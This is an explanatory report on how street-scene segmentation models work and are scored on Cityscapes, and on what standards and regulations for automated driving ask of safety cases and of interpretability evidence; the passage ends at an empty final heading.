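# Interpretability of Street-Scene Segmentation and the Safety Case for Automated Driving

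## What a street-scene segmentation model computes and where it is used

Semantic segmentation assigns one class from a fixed list to every pixel of an image. For a photograph taken from a moving car, the result is a label map, an image of the same size in which every pixel has a class such as road, person or car. Object detection, a related task, draws a box around each car or pedestrian. Segmentation traces outlines instead, and it also covers things that no box fits well, such as the road surface or a hedge. Developers of automated vehicles use it to determine where a car can drive and what is in its way.

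Neural networks now do this work, and they perform well on average but also fail in ways that nobody can predict from how they are built. Anyone who has to show that such a network is safe enough for a vehicle, or judge someone else's claim that it is, needs an assurance case (also called a safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Some of that evidence may come from interpretability research, the study of why a network produces its outputs.

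Most human drivers would easily recognize a person pushing a bicycle across the lane ahead. The shape is awkward for a segmentation model because legs, wheels and frame overlap and the whole outline resembles a cyclist's.

### From photograph to label map

*AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model in enough detail to follow one image through it. The input image has 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values each, or about three million numbers. An encoder, the first part of the network, turns these numbers into coarser grids in which each cell holds a long list of numbers, called features.

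AD-SAM has two encoders. One comes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines objects without labeling them. This encoder divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, passes the resulting 64 × 64 grid through 32 blocks that combine information across patches, and outputs 256 features per patch. The other encoder is ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It produces four grids, ranging from 256 × 256 cells down to 32 × 32. As the grids get coarser, they carry more information about what an object is and less about where its edges are.

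A fusion step merges the two streams at 64 × 64. The decoder, the second half of the network, then enlarges the merged grid to 128 × 128 and 256 × 256, mixing in the finer ResNet grids to sharpen the edges again. It computes 19 scores, one per class, at each of the 256 × 256 positions. Interpolation then enlarges the grid of scores by a factor of four to match the input size. Because the network doesn't compute separate scores for each input pixel, a distant leg three pixels wide, narrower than the spacing between grid positions, may be lost.

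The raw scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_{19}$ of one pixel into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a pixel on the walking person's shin scores 4 for person, 3 for rider and 2 for bicycle, and the other sixteen scores are too low to matter. Softmax converts these three scores to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then labels the pixel as person, the class with the highest value, and the label map keeps only that choice. A pixel with a top value of 0.67 therefore looks the same in the map as one with a top value of 0.99. The softmax values are also less reliable as probabilities than they look. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, call them pseudo-probabilities and list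 overconfidence among the known faults of these models.

Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the ground truth, which is a set of labels that people have usually drawn by hand. The standard measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, the average over pixels of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the correct class is person, the loss at the shin pixel is about 0.41; if it is rider, the loss is 1.41. AD-SAM instead combines four other losses, chosen to help with rare classes, overlap and boundaries. All of these losses are computed from the outputs and the ground truth alone, so a network that recognises a bicycle by its wheels has the same loss as one that recognises it by the person beside it, as long as their outputs agree. Most of the interest in explaining segmentation comes from this fact.

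### Scoring a label map

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU): for a given class, the pixels that the model labelled correctly, divided by all pixels that either the model or the ground truth gives to that class. With TP, FP and FN for true positive, false positive and false negative pixels,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Here is a made-up patch of 100 pixels with the person, the bicycle and some road. Each row shows how the model classified the pixels of one true class.

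| Ground truth | Labelled road | Labelled person | Labelled bicycle | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 79 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Person | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

For the person class, the model found 9 pixels, missed 3 and wrongly added 1, so the IoU is 9/(9+3+1) = 9/13, or 0.69. For bicycle it is 6/(6+3+2) = 6/11, or 0.55, and for road 79/(79+2+1) = 79/82, or 0.96. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the class scores, here 0.73. Pixel accuracy is higher, at 94%, because most of the patch is road.

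On a real benchmark, evaluators pool the pixel counts over the whole test set before computing each class's IoU. A pedestrian who fills half the frame therefore affects the score far more than one sixty metres away, which is one reason mean IoU is a misleading measure of safety.

### Cityscapes and its nineteen classes

Most published scores for street scenes refer to one dataset, described in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016). The researchers drove a car with a stereo camera behind the windscreen through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, in spring, summer and autumn. They picked 5,000 images for fine labelling and 20,000 more for coarse labelling. Fine labelling took more than an hour and a half per image on average, including quality control, or at least 7,500 hours in total. Two people who independently labelled the same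 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels, and on 98% excluding regions that either person had marked as unclear.

The labellers used 30 classes. Cordts and colleagues dropped the rarest from the benchmark, which left 19. The class-by-class results in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) use the same list:

- road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain and sky
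- person and rider
- car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle

The model should label a person walking a bicycle as person and bicycle, but it could easily mislabel the person as rider. It has no class for a deer or a fallen mattress. Since it always picks the highest of 19 class scores, it will assign these objects to one of the existing classes anyway.

The finely annotated images include 2,975 for training and 500 for validation, and most researchers report their scores on the validation images. The remaining 1,525 form the test set, whose labels Cordts and colleagues withheld. They split the data by city, so no city appears in both the training and test sets. Pixels marked void do not count in training or scoring.

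The Cityscapes team deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they believed such weather needs its own data and techniques. Within the fair-weather images, a simple network that they trained as a check scored 3.8 points higher on those from the end of the year than on the whole test set, a difference they attributed to softer light under autumn cloud. A Cityscapes score therefore measures performance only on dry central European streets by day, seen through one type of camera.

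### Convolutional models, transformers and adapted foundation models

DeepLabV3+ is the standard example of a convolutional segmentation model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, built it around a filter with gaps. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter looks at nine neighbouring cells. An atrous filter with rate $r$ computes

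$$y[i] = \sum_k x[i + r\cdot k]\,w[k]$$

so that at $r = 2$ the same nine weights span a 5 × 5 area. Several such filters side by side, with different rates, take in context at several scales without any extra shrinking of the grid. A small decoder then brings back the edges by joining the deep features to early, fine-grained ones. On a general image dataset, PASCAL VOC, this decoder raised mIoU from 77.2% to 78.9%.

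In *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation*, Cheng, Misra and colleagues (2021) introduced Mask2Former, which labels whole regions instead of classifying each pixel separately. The model uses a set of learned vectors called queries, 100 by default. Each query produces a mask (a yes-or-no map of the image) and one class for everything inside it. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, refines the queries over nine layers through attention, a weighted look-up of image features. In each layer, a query can attend only to the area its previous mask covered. A final step combines the masks and their classes into an ordinary label map.

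This difference matters when explaining an error. In DeepLabV3+, a mislabelled patch on the pedestrian's leg comes from many per-pixel classifications, whereas in Mask2Former a single query can cover the whole pedestrian and predict the class "rider", mislabelling all of the person's pixels together. Cheng and colleagues report that Mask2Former has difficulty segmenting small objects, which on a road are usually distant ones.

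Foundation models, the newest type, are large networks that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt. One of them, SAM, learned from over a billion masks on 11 million images, as Landgraf and colleagues note. It outlines whatever a user points at but has no list of classes, so it needs an added component before it can label a street scene. Patel and colleagues froze SAM's 637 million parameters and trained only the other 26.9 million in their model. Landgraf and colleagues added a lightweight decoder to SAM's successor, SAM 2, and retrained the SAM 2 encoder as well. The general image model in *Open Vision Banana* (2026) skips street-scene training. It takes all 19 class names in one prompt, and its largest version, using extra computation at test time, reached 73.9% on Cityscapes without training on any Cityscapes images.

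Recent scores look like this. *Reload-Mamba* (2026) represents a further family, state-space models, which pass information along the image in sequence.

| Model | Kind | Cityscapes mIoU (%) | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabV3+ | convolutional | 79.6 | Landgraf and colleagues |
| Mask2Former | transformer, mask-based | 83.3 | Landgraf and colleagues |
| SAM 2 with a light decoder (large) | adapted foundation model | 82.4 | Landgraf and colleagues |
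| Reload-Mamba | state-space | 83.2 | *Reload-Mamba* |
| AD-SAM | adapted foundation model | 76.3 | Patel and colleagues |
| Open Vision Banana, 9B | general, no Cityscapes training | 73.9 | *Open Vision Banana* |
| SAM 3 | specialist, no Cityscapes training | 65.2 | *Open Vision Banana* |

Small gaps in this table mean little. *Reload-Mamba* warns that Cityscapes results depend heavily on the size of the training crops, the data split, any additional data and whether the model sees each test image at several scales. DeepLabV3+ scored 82.1% on the test set in its original paper, but 79.6% in this table. The AD-SAM figure comes from training that deliberately used little computing power, and DeepLabV3 (the predecessor of DeepLabV3+) reached 72.8% under the same conditions. The published result for DeepLabV3 is 77.2%, which is higher than AD-SAM's. Patel and colleagues show that SAM's features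 help when computing power is limited, and they say that their comparison does not rank AD-SAM against published results. AD-SAM processes only 5 images a second on a workstation graphics card, while the Cityscapes camera recorded 17 a second.

Patel and colleagues report in *AD-SAM* that their model keeps 84.88% of its Cityscapes score when it is tested, without retraining, on BDD100K, a more varied driving dataset. This claim is doubtful because 84.88% is also what results from dividing 64.74, the score they list for AD-SAM trained on BDD100K's own images, by 76.27, its Cityscapes score. The figures for the three rival models match in the same way. Unless this is a remarkable coincidence, the percentage compares two models that were each tested on familiar data, so it is not evidence of how well AD-SAM handles unfamiliar streets.

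### Where segmentation sits in a driving system

A modular driving system has separate components for perception, planning and control. An end-to-end system uses one network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path. Many real designs fall between the two, since an end-to-end network can still produce readable intermediate results.

In a modular driving system, segmentation can be a separate component whose label map feeds the planner. Hofmarcher, Unterthiner, Arjona-Medina and three co-authors argued for this design in *Visual Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving Using Semantic Segmentation* (2019), work that Audi partly funded. They preferred a tiered system centred on segmentation to an end-to-end one because, they reasoned, a system can explain a decision only if it can first show what it took the scene to contain.

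Sharing one encoder among several small decoders, called heads, takes less computation. One head may mark the drivable area, another the lane lines, and another may draw boxes around vehicles. *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (2022), from the trade site 42how, explains why Tesla became dissatisfied with these two-dimensional outputs. Near the horizon, about two pixels determine the depth of a large area. The outputs also miss overhanging obstacles, and some objects belong to no class in the data. In 2022 Tesla presented a network that predicts which parts of the three-dimensional space around the car are occupied. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, now describes the company's driving system as an end-to-end network that uses only cameras, according to a page accompanying his *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote* (2023).

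Segmentation can also serve purely as a training signal. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) documents an open driving network with 68 million parameters. Its developers first train the encoder to segment the scene as seen from above and to predict boxes around objects. They then attach a planner and give it the car's speed, and later some points on the intended route. They use this order because a planner that gets speed from the start can learn to ignore the road and keep the current speed, since that is nearly always right in ordinary driving.

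The finished planner in this design takes as input 64 feature vectors from the encoder previously trained to segment, plus speed and, where available, route points. It does not receive the segmentation itself, so a correct map of the person and bicycle would show that the encoder contained the information, but not that the planner used it. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020), Sadat, Casas and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit trained a network to predict which class of object will occupy which part of the road, and their planner uses those predictions directly to penalize driving there. By contrast, *Driving on Registers* (2026), by Kirby, Boulch and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo, does without intermediate labels such as 3D boxes and trains its driving model from scores assigned to candidate paths.

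The remaining use is offline labelling, which does not require the car to run a segmentation model. Hand labelling is expensive, so developers want models to draw the labels. *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) considers SAM and SAM 2 for this purpose. Elluswamy's 2023 talk had a chapter on automatic labelling of data from Tesla's fleet.

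The largest operators have only partly disclosed what they run today. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and produces "objects, semantics, and rich embeddings". The "semantics" could be a label for each pixel, a label for each lidar point or something else. In *ML at Waymo*, a diagram by Tsui (2026), Waymo's head of machine-learning platform, makes the meaning less clear because it groups semantics with "rationales & text tokens", separately from objects. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, described the 2025 disclosure as revealing "a little more" of the company's proprietary methods.

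In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo reports replacing many specialised modules with fewer, larger models. It rejects a pure end-to-end network as a black box and adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit by Nikkei Business Special, describes a comparable NVIDIA plan in which a classical system and a reasoning model each propose a path and an arbitration layer chooses between them. It is unclear from either description whether the car produces a pixel-level label map.

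An assessor first has to find out which role the model plays, because the same mistake does different damage in each. If the model is a separate module that feeds the planner, labelling a pedestrian's legs as road gives the planner a false map at that moment. If the model is used to label training data, the error becomes part of the ground truth, and a model trained on that data may repeat the error and be scored as correct.

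### A readable map from an unreadable process

A label map is easy to check because people named its classes and each label matches a pixel in the photograph. Anyone can see whether the model has labeled a bicycle correctly. For the same reasons, researchers also use segmentation classes to explain other driving models.

To produce the label map, AD-SAM computes 256 features for each patch, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) contrasts neural networks with early expert systems, whose symbols and rules a person could follow step by step. A neural network learns millions of parameters from data and is too large and abstract to follow that way. A correct label can therefore rest on a poor reason. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond* (Gipiškis, Tsai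 and Kurasova, 2024) cites a network that recognised the sky mainly by the trees next to it, so its label maps would have looked correct until it was used somewhere without trees, such as a desert.

The two broad responses are post-hoc explanation and interpretable design. Post-hoc explanation probes a trained model from outside, for instance by covering parts of the image and watching the output change. This leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, but the explanation can be wrong about the model. Interpretable design builds the model so that some of its inner steps have a meaning, as with the planning costs in the Uber network of Sadat and colleagues. Whether this reduces accuracy is disputed. Gipiškis and colleagues hold that a trade-off is unavoidable once the method alters the network or its training, while Kuznietsov and colleagues mention the view that no such trade-off exists.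 Interpretable design also tends to make only part of a system readable. The Uber network's planning costs have a plain meaning, but the layers that compute them are as opaque as any others.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers the model's output for one image, such as why it labelled the pixels on the far side of the bicycle as rider. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many images, for example that it tends to label people as riders whenever a wheel is near. Gipiškis and colleagues found that most methods for segmentation are local. A safety case needs global claims that cover every pedestrian with a bicycle whom the vehicle is likely to meet, and even many local explanations do not support such a claim without an argument about how the images were chosen.

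## What standards and laws ask for as evidence

Laws determine whether a company may sell or operate an automated vehicle. Standards record engineering practice that a committee has agreed on, and companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them binding. An assessor works with both, and may be a government authority, a testing firm working for one, or an independent engineer hired by the developer.

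These documents entitle an assessor to extensive analysis, testing and argument, but they are much less help in finding out why a segmentation model labelled a walking person as a rider. None of the standards below makes explaining a network's outputs a general condition of acceptance, and published accounts of the laws describe no such duty. Several of these documents do require a developer to show things for which an explanation might be useful evidence.

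### Where assurance cases come from

Most of the newer documents rely on the assurance case, which is much older than automated driving. Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 required a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment, rather than safe in general. For an automated vehicle, the environment is the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, light and traffic the system is designed for.

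British nuclear operators were already arguing for the safety of their plants before a licensing inspectorate in the 1960s. The practice spread after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory. (Li Jun, a Tsinghua University professor interviewed in 新浪汽车's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), dates the first safety cases to an oil platform accident in 1998, which looks like a slip for 1988.)

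Safety cases have also failed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

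One response is to include doubts in the safety argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that adds "defeaters", which are stated reasons a claim could be false. If the claim is that a model recognises pedestrians, one defeater is that the test images contain nobody pushing a bicycle. The developer then has to answer the defeater or acknowledge that it is unresolved.

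Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Boxes for claims connect down to narrower claims and finally to evidence, with side boxes for context such as the ODD. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats structuring the argument as separate from producing the evidence. A developer can have thousands of test reports but no safety case if nobody has set out which claims the reports should support.

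### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the car industry's main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. It covers functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from parts that malfunction, whether through a random hardware fault or a design mistake.

The work begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list what the vehicle could do wrong and rate each hazardous event for severity (S, from 1 to 3), exposure (E, from 1 to 4) and controllability (C, from 1 to 3, where 3 means that the people involved could hardly prevent the harm). A table in the standard turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. Adding the ratings gives the same answer:

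$$S+E+C = 7,\,8,\,9,\,10 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{ASIL A, B, C, D}$$

A lower sum gives the class QM ("quality management"), which requires no special safety measures. Suppose an automated car in a city doesn't brake for the person pushing a bicycle. The harm could be fatal (3), such crossings are common there (4), and no driver is watching (3). The sum is 10, which gives ASIL D, the strictest level.

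An assessor can demand the hazard analysis, the safety goals that follow from it, the design concepts meant to meet them, the test reports and a safety case. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) emphasizes tracing requirements to tests. MISRA, a British-based group that writes guidance on automotive software, published guidelines in 2019 for writing safety case arguments. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) confirms that ISO 26262 requires such an argument.

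The weak point of ISO 26262 for neural networks is its use of the word "malfunction". The standard applies in full if a memory fault corrupts the label map. But if the network runs exactly as trained and labels the person's legs as road, there is no malfunction. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives a driver-assistance example in which an AI perception component is classed only as QM but can still create a safety risk, so an assessor who checks only the ASIL can miss the problem. Engineers wrote ISO 26262 with conventional software in mind, and it does not require an explanation of a learned model.

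### ISO 21448 and functional insufficiencies

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It became a full standard in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019. In the standard, a functional insufficiency is a limit of a correctly built function, such as failing to recognise an unusual pedestrian. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns this limit into hazardous behaviour. For the person with the bicycle, the insufficiency might be that the model confuses walkers with riders whenever a wheel overlaps a leg, and the triggering condition might be a crossing angle that produces this overlap. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

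The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the function or restricting its use. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through exploratory testing and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The evidence includes:

- a specification of the function and its known limits
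- an analysis of insufficiencies and triggering conditions
- acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, with reasons for choosing them
- a verification and validation strategy, and its results
- a documented release decision, and a plan for monitoring the vehicles in use

The evidence needed depends on the acceptance criteria, which the developer proposes. ISO 21448 sets no universal limit on how often a model may miss a pedestrian, so an assessor has to judge both the target and the evidence that the model meets it.

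ISO 21448 doesn't require developers to explain individual outputs, but explanations have a more obvious use under it than under the other documents discussed here. If a model fails on 40 images and developers can show that it relied on the wheel in most of them, they have a candidate triggering condition, not just a list of failures, and can collect more images of it. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses, and the standard includes no test for that.

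ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, combines the two approaches for complete automated driving systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes it as extending ISO 26262 to vehicles in which the driver is no longer the fallback, while including SOTIF principles. These vehicles are mostly at Level 3 or 4 on the industry's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A person must take over when a Level 3 system requests it, while a Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over inside its ODD.

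### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI elements

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements in road vehicles, such as segmentation networks. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

Its main addition is to treat data as part of the safety work. A developer has to derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, specify datasets that fit them, analyse how data errors could cause harm, verify and validate the trained model, plan safety measures for use on the road, and combine all this in an assurance argument. An assessor can therefore require the developer to justify the choice of pedestrians in the training images, which does not fit naturally into an assessment under ISO 26262 alone.

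ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability, along with others such as robustness, among the properties of an AI system that can matter for safety. The developer decides which properties matter for the function and argues for that choice. The standard does not require explainability for every system, and it prescribes no method. A developer could reasonably conclude that heatmaps add nothing to the safety case for a given model.

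ISO's general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that people can understand. This implies that those factors influenced the result, but the definition includes no way to check.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* says that ISO/PAS 8800 brings clarity but also adds another layer to an already complicated field. A developer of one camera function may now need three related analyses, and the separate teams that write them can all overlook the same hazard.

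### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. The first edition came out in 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard consists largely of topics for a safety case to address, graded from mandatory to recommended, and pitfalls that developers have met before. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended topic must give a reason. The standard sets no minimum mileage and no pass mark for perception, but it does require independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether the safety case's claims still hold.

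UL 4600's material on perception and machine learning covers the list of classes as well as the accuracy of the labels. A developer has to argue that the categories a perception system can distinguish are adequate for its ODD, so the lack of a deer class in Cityscapes is an issue for the safety case. UL 4600 doesn't require explanations of a network. A developer can use an explanation as evidence for a claim about perception, but has to justify relying on it, as with any other evidence.

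AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a free method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has no legal force. It covers only the machine-learning component and has six stages: scoping the assurance work, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces documents and part of the safety argument, and AMLAS provides a template for that part.

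In the data stage, for example, the developer writes requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the datasets, then justifies those requirements and shows that the data meet them. If the ODD includes people walking bicycles, a dataset with no examples of them is incomplete. During training, the developer keeps a log of important decisions and the reasons for them. Verification uses data that the training team has not seen.

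AMLAS requires safety requirements to cover performance and robustness, but not interpretability. The guidance mentions interpretability as a softer constraint that can affect whether people accept a component, and a developer who makes it a safety requirement must link it to a safety outcome. This condition seems sensible, because an assessor can't check a requirement that "the model shall be explainable" but can check whether engineers are able to find the cause of a missed pedestrian within a set time.

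### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains why the rules were issued as two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, where an authority approves a vehicle model before sale, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law.

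Both texts require an audited safety management system (the company's processes for handling risk) and a safety case showing that the driving system presents no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After launch, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. The vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

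The performance requirements are broad. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, quotes the draft's requirements that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system must "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements or mandatory technology in the draft. None of this wording is specific to segmentation. An assessor can question the model only through the safety case. If the manufacturer's argument relies on recognising pedestrians, the assessor can question the evidence for that recognition. According to Sidley, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests to support a claim. An assessor could presumably use that power to request an analysis of why a model failed.

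The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle-regulation documents, leaves it to the manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies this concept. The manufacturer may model a reference driver or describe the behaviour expected of one. The draft favours no approach over another, so two manufacturers can define the benchmark differently.

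Sandhu and colleagues report that the framework assumes the vehicle does no online learning that changes its driving. A draft paper on AI in vehicle safety, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new system version that needs fresh verification, validation and assessment. The same reasoning should apply to explanations, because a study of which cues the old model used to identify bicycles is weak evidence about its replacement.

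Explainability has come up most directly in a debate about what to add. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems. The summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists concerns about their black-box nature: limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues before discussing requirements specific to such systems. A work plan on GlobalAutoRegs has final draft amendments due no later than January 2029, so any explainability requirement from this process would be years away.

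UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. That may be right for the global technical regulation, but the agreement behind Regulation No. 185, the binding text, gives governments six months to object to a new regulation, so early 2027 is more likely for that one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance document isn't final either, and the World Forum will consider it for possible adoption in March 2027.

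### European type approval and the AI Act

The EU has had its own rule for fully automated vehicles since 2022, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. It combines performance requirements and tests with manufacturer documentation. According to its recital, the systems are so complex that tests need to be supplemented with proof that the systems are "free of unreasonable safety risks" over their lifetime. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to incorporate Regulation No. 185 into type approval soon.

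In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 2(2) of the AI Act exempts products under the vehicle type-approval laws from most of the Act. A pedestrian-recognition model in a car therefore does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 13, which requires such systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the people deploying them to interpret the output. However, other articles oblige the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules on AI safety components.

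A vehicle assessor therefore can't cite Article 13 directly and has to wait for the Commission to add a similar requirement to vehicle law. Even then, the article concerns the people who use the system. A system may satisfy it if a fleet operator can interpret a warning on a screen, even if nobody knows why the network produced a label.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles as self-driving. The government must publish safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads become safer overall. The Act makes it an offence for the responsible companies to withhold safety information or give false information, but it has no rule on explaining neural networks. The details depend on secondary legislation. In *UN automated driving regulation*,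 Gardner (2026) wrote in July 2026 that this legislation was still to come and expected the UN rules to inform the technical requirements.

The United States has no approval step for new vehicles. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), these standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems. State governments have the main authority over how driverless vehicles operate on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects once vehicles are in use, and according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a standing order requires companies to report certain crashes to the agency.

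No federal body can require a safety case before a driverless car goes into service. That may change slowly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requested comments on the draft UN text, including on conflicts with existing US standards. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. In July 2026 NHTSA also opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and it is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand the agency's authority and replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

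### China's mandatory standard

China has gone furthest towards combining a safety case with compulsory tests. Its standard, GB 44721-2026, appeared on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry announced it on 4 August. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reports that it replaces a voluntary standard from 2024.

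Manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests during development. Internet Info Agency (2026) called the safety case the main new institutional feature of the June draft. IGARR's *China* (2026), a regulatory notice from March, lists both safety-case assessment and conformity tests among the methods. In January, China's representative told a UN session that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

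According to Li Jun's interview, a manufacturer must now be able to say why the system is safe within its ODD, what arguments, data and assumptions support that claim, and what risk remains. A developer can try to answer all of this from test results alone. None of these reports mentions a duty to explain a network's outputs.

### Two newer standards, on simulation and on AI failures

The UN rules and the Chinese standard both rely on simulation, so someone has to judge when a simulator can be trusted. ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (5 November 2026). It covers three levels: how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it, and how the tester uses it. It can support evidence for approval under Regulation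 No. 185 but doesn't replace that regulation's requirements.

A simulator can reproduce braking distances accurately and still draw bicycles whose thin spokes and reflections look nothing like those in a camera image. Its results would then be poor evidence about the segmentation label map, even though they are good evidence about the brakes. An assessor should therefore check what the developer qualified the simulator for.

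The other project is at a much earlier stage. CRI's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster, announced in September that Chinese and American experts will jointly lead work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles. According to CRI, existing international standards offer general principles but no detailed rules for applying them to automated driving. Li Bo, a researcher at a Chinese automotive standards institute, said the new standard should turn such principles into measurable criteria, and that automated driving should fail at most once per 10,000 operating hours. The project would divide this figure among AI subsystems and scenarios.

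So the target applies to the whole driving system, and a segmentation model would be allotted only a share of it. CRI's report doesn't define a failure. It can't mean one wrongly labelled pixel, because every current model would exceed the limit within a second. If it means a hazardous event on the road, one per 10,000 hours is a lenient limit for a large fleet, and demonstrating even that takes a lot of driving. The project also plans to address poor interpretability, among other problems of large AI models, through requirements on architecture, model design and data. It is the only one of these initiatives that starts from the interpretability problem, but it has no agreed text yet.

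### Fixed tests and argued cases

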